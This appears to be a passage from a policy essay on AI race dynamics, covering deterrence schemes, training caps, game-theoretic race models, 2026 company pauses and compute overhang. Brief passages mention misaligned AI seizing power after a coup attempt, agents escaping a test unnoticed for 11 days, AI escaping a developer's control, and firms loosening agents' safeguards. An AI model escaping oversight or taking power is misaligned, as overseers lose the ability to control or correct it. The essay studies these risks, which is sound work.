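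Public models near the frontier mainly weaken the last of these, exclusive access, because nobody keeps it for long if the opposition can download a model almost as good. Public models do little to counter a loyal army. If a president controls 50,000 armed robots and his opponents control none, the opponents could run the same model and might get excellent advice from it, but they would still have no robots.

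A training limit would stop the gap between a private model and public ones from growing, and might delay AI that can replace an entire army. It would not stop a government from giving weapons to the models it already has. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend rules on how governments use AI, checks for secret loyalties, sharing the best models with several institutions, and buying military AI from more than one supplier.

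Their account depends on AI far more capable than today's, and on governments handing over weapons without these checks. It may also leave out who would end up in charge. One commenter on the report argues that someone who attempted an AI-enabled coup would probably make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to control it. If so, preventing human coups would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

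### Deterring a bid for dominance

Rival states would be unlikely to wait while a competitor gained a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons before the Soviets could build their own. The essay then describes a scenario in which the United States is on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, and China might consider drastic action such as missile strikes on American data centres.

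Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use this threat to create stability. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every state would expect this, none would try.

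In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and the attacker can't hide a missile launch. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, so it has to know what the project is doing and when it is about to become dangerous.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) mainly objects that a rival's progress is harder to see than MAIM assumes. Events in 2026 support this criticism. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its own agents had escaped their test, and a foreign intelligence service would have had even less to go on. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that states would have to be able to interrupt progress before anyone built AI smarter than people.

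Rivals would have much less time to respond if a feedback loop had begun. Suppose a rival needs two months to notice the loop, check the evidence and agree to act. If the leader's capability doubled every four months, it would grow by about 40% in that time. If it doubled every month, it would quadruple, and the leader might use part of the improvement to defend its data centres.

Better cyber defences could make deterrence more dangerous as well as less effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to a race, because each side would slow down as its rival did. But it warns that sabotage could lead to war. If companies made their projects very resistant to cyberattack, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic missiles. The paper also says deterrence might hold back the most advanced projects for a while but probably could not stop AI progress for good.

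Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that states would probably threaten to sabotage a rival about to gain an insurmountable lead, whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful question is how to make these threats less likely to cause a war. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it does not show that threatening it would keep anyone safe.

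MAIM and a training agreement could reinforce each other. Inspectors who count chips and check training runs would give each side much of the information it needs, and a written limit would make clear which projects each side considers too dangerous. Without a limit, one government could mistake an ordinary training run for an attempt at dominance.

### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic draws a different lesson from the danger of a decisive advantage, arguing that if some country is going to have the best AI, it should be a democracy. One reason is that automated surveillance would free authoritarian rulers from relying on human enforcers. Anthropic also says that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been the first to get a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself, and could have used it on American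 infrastructure.

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028. It thinks they could get there by stopping chip smuggling, ending Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and cracking down on distillation. In May, American export law covered selling chips but not renting them out remotely, so a Chinese company could train on banned chips in Southeast Asia. The United States has since tightened its rules on renting.

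Computing power is central to the plan because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Anthropic expects AI research by AI systems to strengthen this effect. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Anthropic makes two other arguments for a long lead. The first is that a close race would pressure companies to skip safety work. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* raises the same concern and says that every month of lead matters for safety. The second is that the United States would have more influence over China in AI safety talks if it were far ahead.

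But rivals might fear a twelve-month lead. Twelve months is a factor of eight in capability if capability doubles every four months, and a factor of about 4,000 if it doubles every month. Anthropic expects the American advantage to deter aggression, but a government that expected to fall that far behind might instead act before that happened, as in the three-month scenario.

Whoever held the lead would also have to be trustworthy. American companies would be 12 to 24 months ahead of China, and if public models continued to come mainly from Chinese developers, those companies might be just as far ahead of American citizens. That would make the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues more likely inside the United States. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make its concern about authoritarian governments wrong.

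Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage and warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. It also says that a country with slightly weaker models could get ahead by adopting them faster across its economy and army. On that view, a lead in models may bring considerable bargaining power without becoming decisive.

### What a shared ceiling does to the leader's advantage

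A ceiling on training that binds every leading country would limit the strategic advantage any of them could gain, rather than determine which of them gets ahead. *Against racing to AGI* treats such cooperation, along with deterrence, as a better option than a race. Kokotajlo has moved in the same direction. Under "AI 2040", a plan he published with co-authors, the United States and China would delay superintelligence and let each other see much of their AI research, so that neither has to race out of fear of what the other is doing. He discussed the plan with Lawfare on a podcast.

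In the worked example, a cap that held would prevent the jump from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16, because nobody would start the feedback loop. The existing factor of 2 might remain, depending on the height of the cap. A cap just above the largest run so far would let followers catch up, while the much lower one in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement could preserve the leader's advantage for years. China would have an obvious reason to reject such a deal, unless the leaders agreed to lock away their best models or share them.

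Neither version removes the leader's advantage in computing power. With 11 times as many chips, the United States could run 11 times as many copies of the same model, or use 11 times as much computing on each answer. By Ord's rule of thumb, the second option would help about as much as making the training run five times larger. This advantage stays roughly constant as long as the ratio of chips does, whereas a lead in a feedback loop grows.

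The ratio might not stay constant, because a training ceiling doesn't stop anyone from buying chips and, by Anthropic's figures, China is falling further behind in making them. Under a ceiling combined with strict chip controls, China would have to give up its chance of catching up in models and accept a growing disadvantage in computing power. Negotiators could try to solve this by limiting each side's total number of chips, or by letting China buy more chips for monitored sites where inspectors check that the chips only run existing models. Anthropic would probably object to the second option, since it wants fewer advanced chips to reach China.

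A secret programme above the ceiling is the greatest danger for a country that keeps its word. In an open race, a small secret programme falls behind, because everyone else keeps improving. Under a ceiling the others stand still, so even slow progress becomes a lead. Suppose that a leading company with 100,000 chips would double its capability every four months, and that a programme with a hundredth of the chips works at a tenth of the speed, as in the research model used earlier. A secret programme that started at the ceiling would then make this much progress:

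| Hidden chips | Time to double capability | Advantage after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 months | 1.5 times |
| 10,000 | 13 months | 4 times |
| 50,000 | 6 months | 19 times |

A cheater with 10,000 hidden chips would be further ahead after two years than today's leader is in the open race. That many H100s would cost about $300 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. Many governments could afford that, but hiding the chips would be harder. The draft agreement would leave sets of up to 16 chips unmonitored, so a cheater who split the chips into sets of that size would need 625 separate sites. Chips spread over that many sites are much less useful for a large training run.

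Bostrom expected large projects to be easy to monitor and small projects kept secret from the start to be hard to trace. A training ceiling fits this fairly well, because the small projects in the table are also the least dangerous. However, a cheater could avoid much of the work by stealing a better model. One of KatjaGrace's readers pointed out that a country leaving a shared nuclear project has to build its own reactors, while one leaving a shared AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. An agreement would therefore need security for companies' existing private models as strict as its monitoring for new ones.

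If inspectors found the programme with 10,000 chips after two years, a leading company that restarted with its 100,000 chips would need about 11 months to catch up. It seems unlikely that the cheater could turn a fourfold advantage into control of the world in that time, against countries with nuclear weapons and far more computing power. A programme with 50,000 chips, or one that had started a fast feedback loop, would be much harder to catch up with, so inspectors need to find large hidden clusters within months rather than years.

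## Pressure from the race to the frontier

The fear that a rival will get ahead can do harm even if no rival does. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reports that his colleagues kept worrying until the first test in 1945, which they carried out anyway. The Americans had built the bomb partly because they feared that Germany would get one first, but Germany had surrendered before the test.

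Racing to the frontier is a risk in itself because each AI developer has a reason to take less care when others might get there first. A training limit could remove much of that pressure. Public models might also reduce it by making it less valuable to win, but they bring in more competitors.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two companies are racing to build a powerful model, and each can be careful or fast. The chance of a disaster that ruins both is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 25% if both are. A fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time, and otherwise the odds are even. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 after a disaster. A fast company with a careful rival can then expect 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

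| A company's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 0.475 | 0.17 |
| If it is fast | 0.68 | 0.375 |

Each company does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast, and each can expect 0.375 instead of the 0.475 they would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* shows that supporters of a national race see the contest with China in the same way, but objects that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If a rival copies whatever a company does, the company can expect 0.475 by being careful and 0.375 by going fast, so care is better.

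Now suppose there is a public model almost as good as the winner's. The loser can build products on it and keep many of its customers, so it gets 0.7 instead of nothing:

| A company's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 0.808 | 0.646 |
| If it is fast | 0.799 | 0.638 |

Care is now the better reply in both columns, but only by a small margin. The choice changes only when the loser's share reaches about 0.67, so a public model that left the loser 0.6 would make no difference. A public model would also do little to encourage care if winning meant a decisive strategic advantage, because the loser's share would again be close to zero. American companies kept racing in 2026 with public models only months behind them, which suggests that they still think winning is worth far more than coming second.

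The prospect of a worse disaster can also make companies careful. In the original example, care becomes the better reply if a disaster would harm each company by more than about twice the value of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes that this works in general, arguing that the fear of coming second can make players race however large the shared catastrophe is. The size of the disaster matters only if one company's care lowers the total risk, as it does by ten percentage points in the example. If a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, holding back would protect nobody.

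### What rivals know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. The 0.7 in the example above corresponds to an enmity of 0.3.

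If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. A leader with a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 would run an 80% risk of disaster. With a margin of 1 or more it would take every precaution.

The surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With µ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

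| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0% | 24% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 17% | 43% | 43% |

A team that knows it is weak doesn't expect to win often, so it loses little by taking risks. A leader that knows a rival is close cuts precautions to stay in front. Teams that don't know their own strength or their rivals' have neither of these reasons to take risks.

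The table also shows both effects of public models. If they leave losers better off and so cut enmity from 1 to 0.3, the danger between two fully informed teams falls from 42% to 14%. But a good public model also lets more teams compete, and the danger rises to 31% with five teams and slightly above 42% with eight. Teams that start from the same download may also be closer in skill. Halving µ to 1 to reflect this would raise the two-team danger from 14% to 27%.

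This very simple model assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the margin, and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, that a disaster hits every firm equally. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart but drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. On balance, risk is lower when states know everyone's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless a small lead nearly decides the race. A state that overestimates its rival may also take risks it would have avoided had it known the truth.

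### Close races and frustrated followers

In a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader depends on who is behind. Two states learn about a risky technology over time, and each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race does.

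If enmity is moderate, or the state behind has little chance of winning, that state waits until it catches up before gambling, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the state behind has a decent chance, it gambles on the technology it already has. Catching up then makes it safer, because it can get the same performance with less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, those level with the leader can hope to win honestly, and those slightly behind may be tempted to cut a corner.

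Publishing weights could therefore help or harm. A country already close behind the leaders might become more cautious if a public model closed the gap. A country that had no chance of catching up could become able to compete, and then act recklessly. Stafford and colleagues warn of this second effect in a world where great powers can no longer keep secrets, and suspect that extra competitors would add to the risk. Their paper is a preliminary draft about states deploying weapons rather than companies training models, but rushing to train a successor to a downloaded model is a similar gamble.

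### When companies can hold back together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why. In their model, two firms advance until they stop for good, and going further raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

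If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the race ends before the risk grows too large. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind before its rival noticed. Trust matters as much as speed, because a firm that thinks its rival will probably never stop has no reason to stop either. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can do harm at first, because each firm prefers to wait and see whether the other stops.

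In a later paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster can happen only while the best model is ahead of it. If the yearly risk is constant whenever that is so, two values decide how the firms behave:

lower value = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper value = (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of a firm's top speed, α is how fast its own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. If α is 30% a year, β is 20% and g is one half, the lower value is 5% a year and the upper one is 15%. If the risk is below 5%, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. Above 15%, constant racing no longer makes sense, even against a rival that always races. Between the two, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, so an agreement or a public commitment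 could move them to pacing without much enforcement.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises to 0.8, the two values fall to 2% and 6%. A public model that makes a lead less profitable would also help by lowering α. However, the calculation covers only two firms, so it leaves out any newcomers the public model brings in.

Secret models make pacing harder because a firm that breaks a slowdown can build a bigger lead if its rival sees the new model only when it goes on sale. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the rival sees the model soon enough. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so this is a practical problem.

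### Pauses and delays in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts much the same, because a leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead.

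By autumn the companies were accepting some delays. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face incident.

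Also on 30 November, Anthropic said it had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the protection of its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

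In the two-firm example, a company that takes care alone gives up more than half of its expected payoff, so these decisions need explaining. The summer's incidents may have made a disaster look more likely or more damaging. A reputation for safety may also be worth something. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The evidence is his own account, and Anthropic gains from a reputation for safety.

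Critics doubt that the delays amount to much. The blog Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check the delay, because they did not see the original November date and will not see the day training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors on 26 October, as a business risk, before its shares began trading. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes there was some delay. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call to slow down, and two more models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

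In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI needed six more generations to escape Anthropic's control, the waits would delay that by 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic wants the law to require longer waits but won't adopt them unless its competitors do. In his view, anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying that, whatever others do. His disagreement with the companies is over the tradeoff in the two-firm example, where a company that takes care alone against a fast rival cuts its own payoff from 0.375 to 0.17 but also cuts everyone's risk of disaster from 25% to 15%.

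### Shared rules and competition law

On 30 November, both companies asked for shared rules. OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, and those limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, since stronger models have been harder to monitor.

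OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of four means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Companies would have to test on the same text, and none could have trained on it. Models with equal perplexity could still differ in hacking or other skills after further training, so the other tests would matter a great deal. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on the monitoring needed at each step.

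OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity figures over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, such openness makes it easier for companies to slow down together. Judging by Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness could also make a leader hurry when it sees how close its rivals are. Publishing is probably safer with an agreed limit, because a company that finds a rival close behind then has less room to speed up.

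Tech Trenches criticizes OpenAI's proposal for having no numerical threshold, no timeline and no body to enforce it. Amodei's proposed law goes further by having government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models and allowing regulators to block a release or even a training run. But Tech Trenches notes that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Washington, reported in October, was much weaker. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have sought a court order to stop a model, and only if the model was about to cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

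The companies want governments involved partly because of competition law. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back what they produce, so a pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to train weaker models could look like a cartel. In September, Altman said that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before giving the public more confidence, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He was thinking of steps each company can take by itself, such as using independent auditors. A joint ceiling on the next model poses a much harder antitrust problem.

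A law would avoid most of this problem because companies would be obeying a common rule instead of making a deal. Companies could also slow down without an agreement if each responded to what the other did, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but exchanging sensitive information with a competitor can also raise legal questions. Either way, critics worry that the rules would protect the companies that ask for them. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic can easily bear the costs of testing, resident evaluators and compulsory waits after raising $81 billion on the stock market, while a smaller laboratory trying to reach the frontier would have far less money to pay for them.

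An American law would not bind the Chinese companies that publish most of the best public models. In September, President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'*. A company that accepts a domestic rule may still face a government that wants it to hurry. Altman has said that OpenAI would most clearly need official support for international coordination.

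### Races that a training limit would leave

A verified limit on training would solve the two-firm problem by removing the fast option. Each company would get 0.475 instead of 0.375, so both should prefer a limit that binds them both. But companies and governments would still compete in other ways.

Under a cap on computation, companies would still race for better algorithms, because the company that got the most out of each permitted FLOP would have an advantage. If efficiency kept tripling every year, after two years a run at Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Companies would have a strong reason to adopt new methods before checking how they affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic says that it now assesses whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training, but a hurried competitor could skip that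 precaution. The draft agreement would restrict this research too, but inspectors can detect a large cluster of chips more easily than research on algorithms.

Companies would also still compete to sell products. Even if they all had to keep roughly their current models, they could attract customers by charging less or giving their agents more freedom to act. Uber's engineers turned off emergency braking to make their car look better, and a company could loosen an agent's safeguards for the same reason. But developers would have longer to find a model's faults before replacing it. Public models would intensify this competition for customers, because anyone could build a rival product without training a model.

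Military use is probably the most dangerous of the three. Armies could still put existing models into drones, intelligence analysis and cyberattacks, and each might rush for fear that another would do so first. Stafford and colleagues give an older example. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if they could not reach him. He knew that this made accidental nuclear war more likely.

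A training limit would help armies by giving them time to learn how new capabilities fail, since the riskiest time is often just after a capability appears. But safety work during the limit could encourage governments to use weapons they had been holding back. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, two states with low enmity hold back their most powerful technology while each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but use it at every stage once the risk is below about 17%. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A much larger cut would make everyone safer, so it may be better to wait before sharing small safety advances with military rivals. Lower enmity never raised the risk in Stafford and colleagues' calculations.

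## What delay is worth while capability spreads

A limit on frontier training gains the most time when it covers the developers of public models as well as the leading companies. If it covers only the leading companies, the developers behind them catch up, pass them and keep advancing.

At the pace Epoch measures, public models would reach today's best level about seven months after the leaders stopped. The table shows how many index points above that level the best model anywhere would be later:

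| Who stops | After one year | After two years | Delay gained after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14 points | 28 points | None |
| Only the leaders, and followers keep their pace | 6 points | 20 points | 7 months |
| Only the leaders, and followers halve their pace after catching up | 3 points | 10 points | 15 months |
| Everyone, at today's best level | 0 | 0 | 24 months |

If followers kept their pace, public models would be just as good after two years as without a limit. The limit would only have prevented the stronger private models, including the ones that give defenders their head start.

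Catching up could also take less than seven months. Cloutier and colleagues found that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading company pulls ahead with a research advance and the others then work out what it did and catch up. So far, open-weight developers have taken half as long in each cycle as in the one before to match the first private model. A freeze would stop new cycles from starting, so followers could finish copying the last advance.

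On the other hand, developers might stop publishing their weights once they took the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that companies often change their minds about this. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek-R1. A developer that had just taken the world lead would have a stronger reason than either company to keep its weights private.

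### What followers owe to the leaders' models

Whether followers could keep progressing as fast after catching up depends on how much of their progress comes from the leaders. Most followers have far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Followers can make up for this by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

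Followers could overtake the leaders only by inventing better methods, and Epoch's analyst doubts that they do so faster than the leaders. Testing a new method takes a lot of computing power, and most of the big advances came from companies that had it. Copying helps both leaders and followers, but it takes time. A small team of academics needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, and even a developer that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

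Distillation helps followers more than leaders. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, so distillation reduced the data needed by at most sixfold there. Distillation works less well as the distilled model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The analyst tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold without closing it.

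In the best-documented case, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, estimates that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter, while Moonshot's 3.4 million and MiniMax's 13 million came to perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's comparable dataset had 20 billion. That much data could noticeably improve the later stages of training, but Lambert doesn't think it is a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies can do.

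In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important. Developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task, and another model's attempts are a poor substitute. He thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 to have been distilled from it. He also finds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from. Lambert works on open models, so he has relevant experience but also an interest in the answer.

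During a freeze, companies could still sell access to their existing models, so followers could keep distilling those models until they caught up. After that, developers could train open models on one another's outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American developer Thinking Machines already used data from Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its model Inkling. A student model can also outperform its teacher. Lambert gives the example of a period when Claude Sonnet was ahead of Claude Opus, largely because it had learned so well from Opus.

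Followers would therefore probably slow down but not stop. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be twice as far behind if they could not follow American companies closely, so half the present pace is a plausible guess. Followers that are short of chips could be much slower than that, since most progress at the frontier comes from larger training runs, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026).

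### How a cap on computation wears away

Even a cap on training computation that everyone obeys restricts less over time, because better methods get more out of the same computation. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That is a factor of about three a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this estimate with two others, of about three and four. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* gives a newer estimate of six.

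| Time since the cap began | Value of a fixed cap at 3 times a year | Value at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 36 times |
| 5 years | 243 times | 7,776 times |

Different definitions probably explain part of the difference between three and six. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, while index scores also reflect the later stages.

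If training methods at the start of an agreement were as good as those behind GPT-5, a run at Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would match GPT-5's training run, estimated at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after 3.8 years at the slower rate of improvement or 2.3 years at the faster one. To offset improvements in methods, the agreement's members would have to lower the cap after two years to about 10²³ FLOP at the slower rate or 3 × 10²² at the faster one.

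*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that lowering the cap eventually stops working, because dangerous training would fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored need about two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years of improvement in training methods, the same chips could get the same result in 80 days at the slower rate of improvement, or 20 days at the faster one. Limits on computation would no longer control AI if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough for dangerous training.

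Methods might not keep improving this fast under a cap, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help mainly in large runs. These were the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over the long run, so progress that seemed to come with time may have come with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found that gains vary widely with scale. The transformer cuts the computation needed by a factor of 10 to 50 in large runs, while some other methods help little or hurt in small ones.

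Developers can improve their training data without a bigger run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the gains, though different statistical assumptions could change some of its estimates almost tenfold. Rules against research on algorithms might not stop people from writing better practice problems for a model. AI systems that do research could also speed up progress on algorithms and data. A yearly factor of three is a reasonable planning figure for a cap, but nobody has tested it when training runs have stopped growing.

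MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, of 16 to 60 times a year, but these measure how fast the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Followers can copy known methods, distil the leader's model and tune for tests the leader has already passed. A developer trying to do something new under the cap has none of this help. Multiplying the cap by 60 each year would therefore be a mistake, since it would make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP equivalent to about 55 times GPT-5's after two years. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds a similar contrast among models without reasoning training. The computation needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, while the methods that all developers shared made computation only 7.5 times as productive.

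The higher figures matter for how quickly signatories under a low cap could reach the frozen frontier, since someone has already reached it. If the computation needed to match GPT-5 fell 16- to 60-fold a year, it would drop below 10²⁴ FLOP after 12 to 18 months and below 10²² after two to three years. If the best private models took ten times as much computation as GPT-5, each wait would be seven to ten months longer. A low cap that also bound open-weight developers could therefore keep public models below the frontier for a year or more, instead of seven months.

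People could also improve existing models. Anyone who downloads Kimi K2.5 gets the results of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, almost six times the cap. If an agreement counted only new computation, it would allow a developer to add nearly 10²⁴ FLOP of further training. Better tools, such as software that lets a model run its own code and check the results, would also help. If further training and tools doubled a model's value each year on top of the threefold gain from pre-training, the cap would be 36 times looser after two years. An agreement therefore has to count the computation that went into a model before its new developer downloaded it.

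### Overhang

Overhang is computing power or know-how that piles up unused during a restraint and that developers could use at once when it ends. If, during a two-year cap, companies added enough chips to make their largest possible run four times bigger each year, and methods improved threefold a year, a company could then start a run worth about 150 times the last one. Without the cap, it would have reached the same point through several generations of models, and people could have learned from the faults of each. Opponents of a pause argue that it would replace those steps with one dangerous jump.

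The jump would not bring the danger earlier than it would have come without a cap, and researchers would have had two more years to prepare. The objection therefore holds only if losing the intermediate models does more harm than two years of preparation does good. The overhang would also be smaller if progress in methods depends on larger runs. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, but chips bought to run existing models could later train new ones.

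Finke suggests raising a cap in steps, which would restore successive generations of models. Each model would be somewhat stronger than the last, and regulators could see how it behaved before allowing the next. But chips and methods would keep improving by a combined factor of about 12 a year while the cap rose. If the cap rose more slowly than that, the overhang would never shrink, and the agreement would become a lasting limit on the pace of AI development.

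The "AI 2040" scenario includes a limit of this kind in Plan A, its preferred course. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how countries in the scenario trade permits for computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year.

How an agreement ends also affects the size of the overhang. Developers who knew the end date and were confident that nobody would renew the agreement could spend the last months stockpiling chips and planning larger runs. Finke thinks the agreement might then need extra limits on these preparations, which would be harder to enforce.

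Very short pauses have the same problem. Häggström's figure of 84 days gained from Anthropic's 14-day waits holds only if no progress happens and no overhang builds up during them. Researchers who spent each wait planning their next experiments would recover some of that time.

### What the time is for

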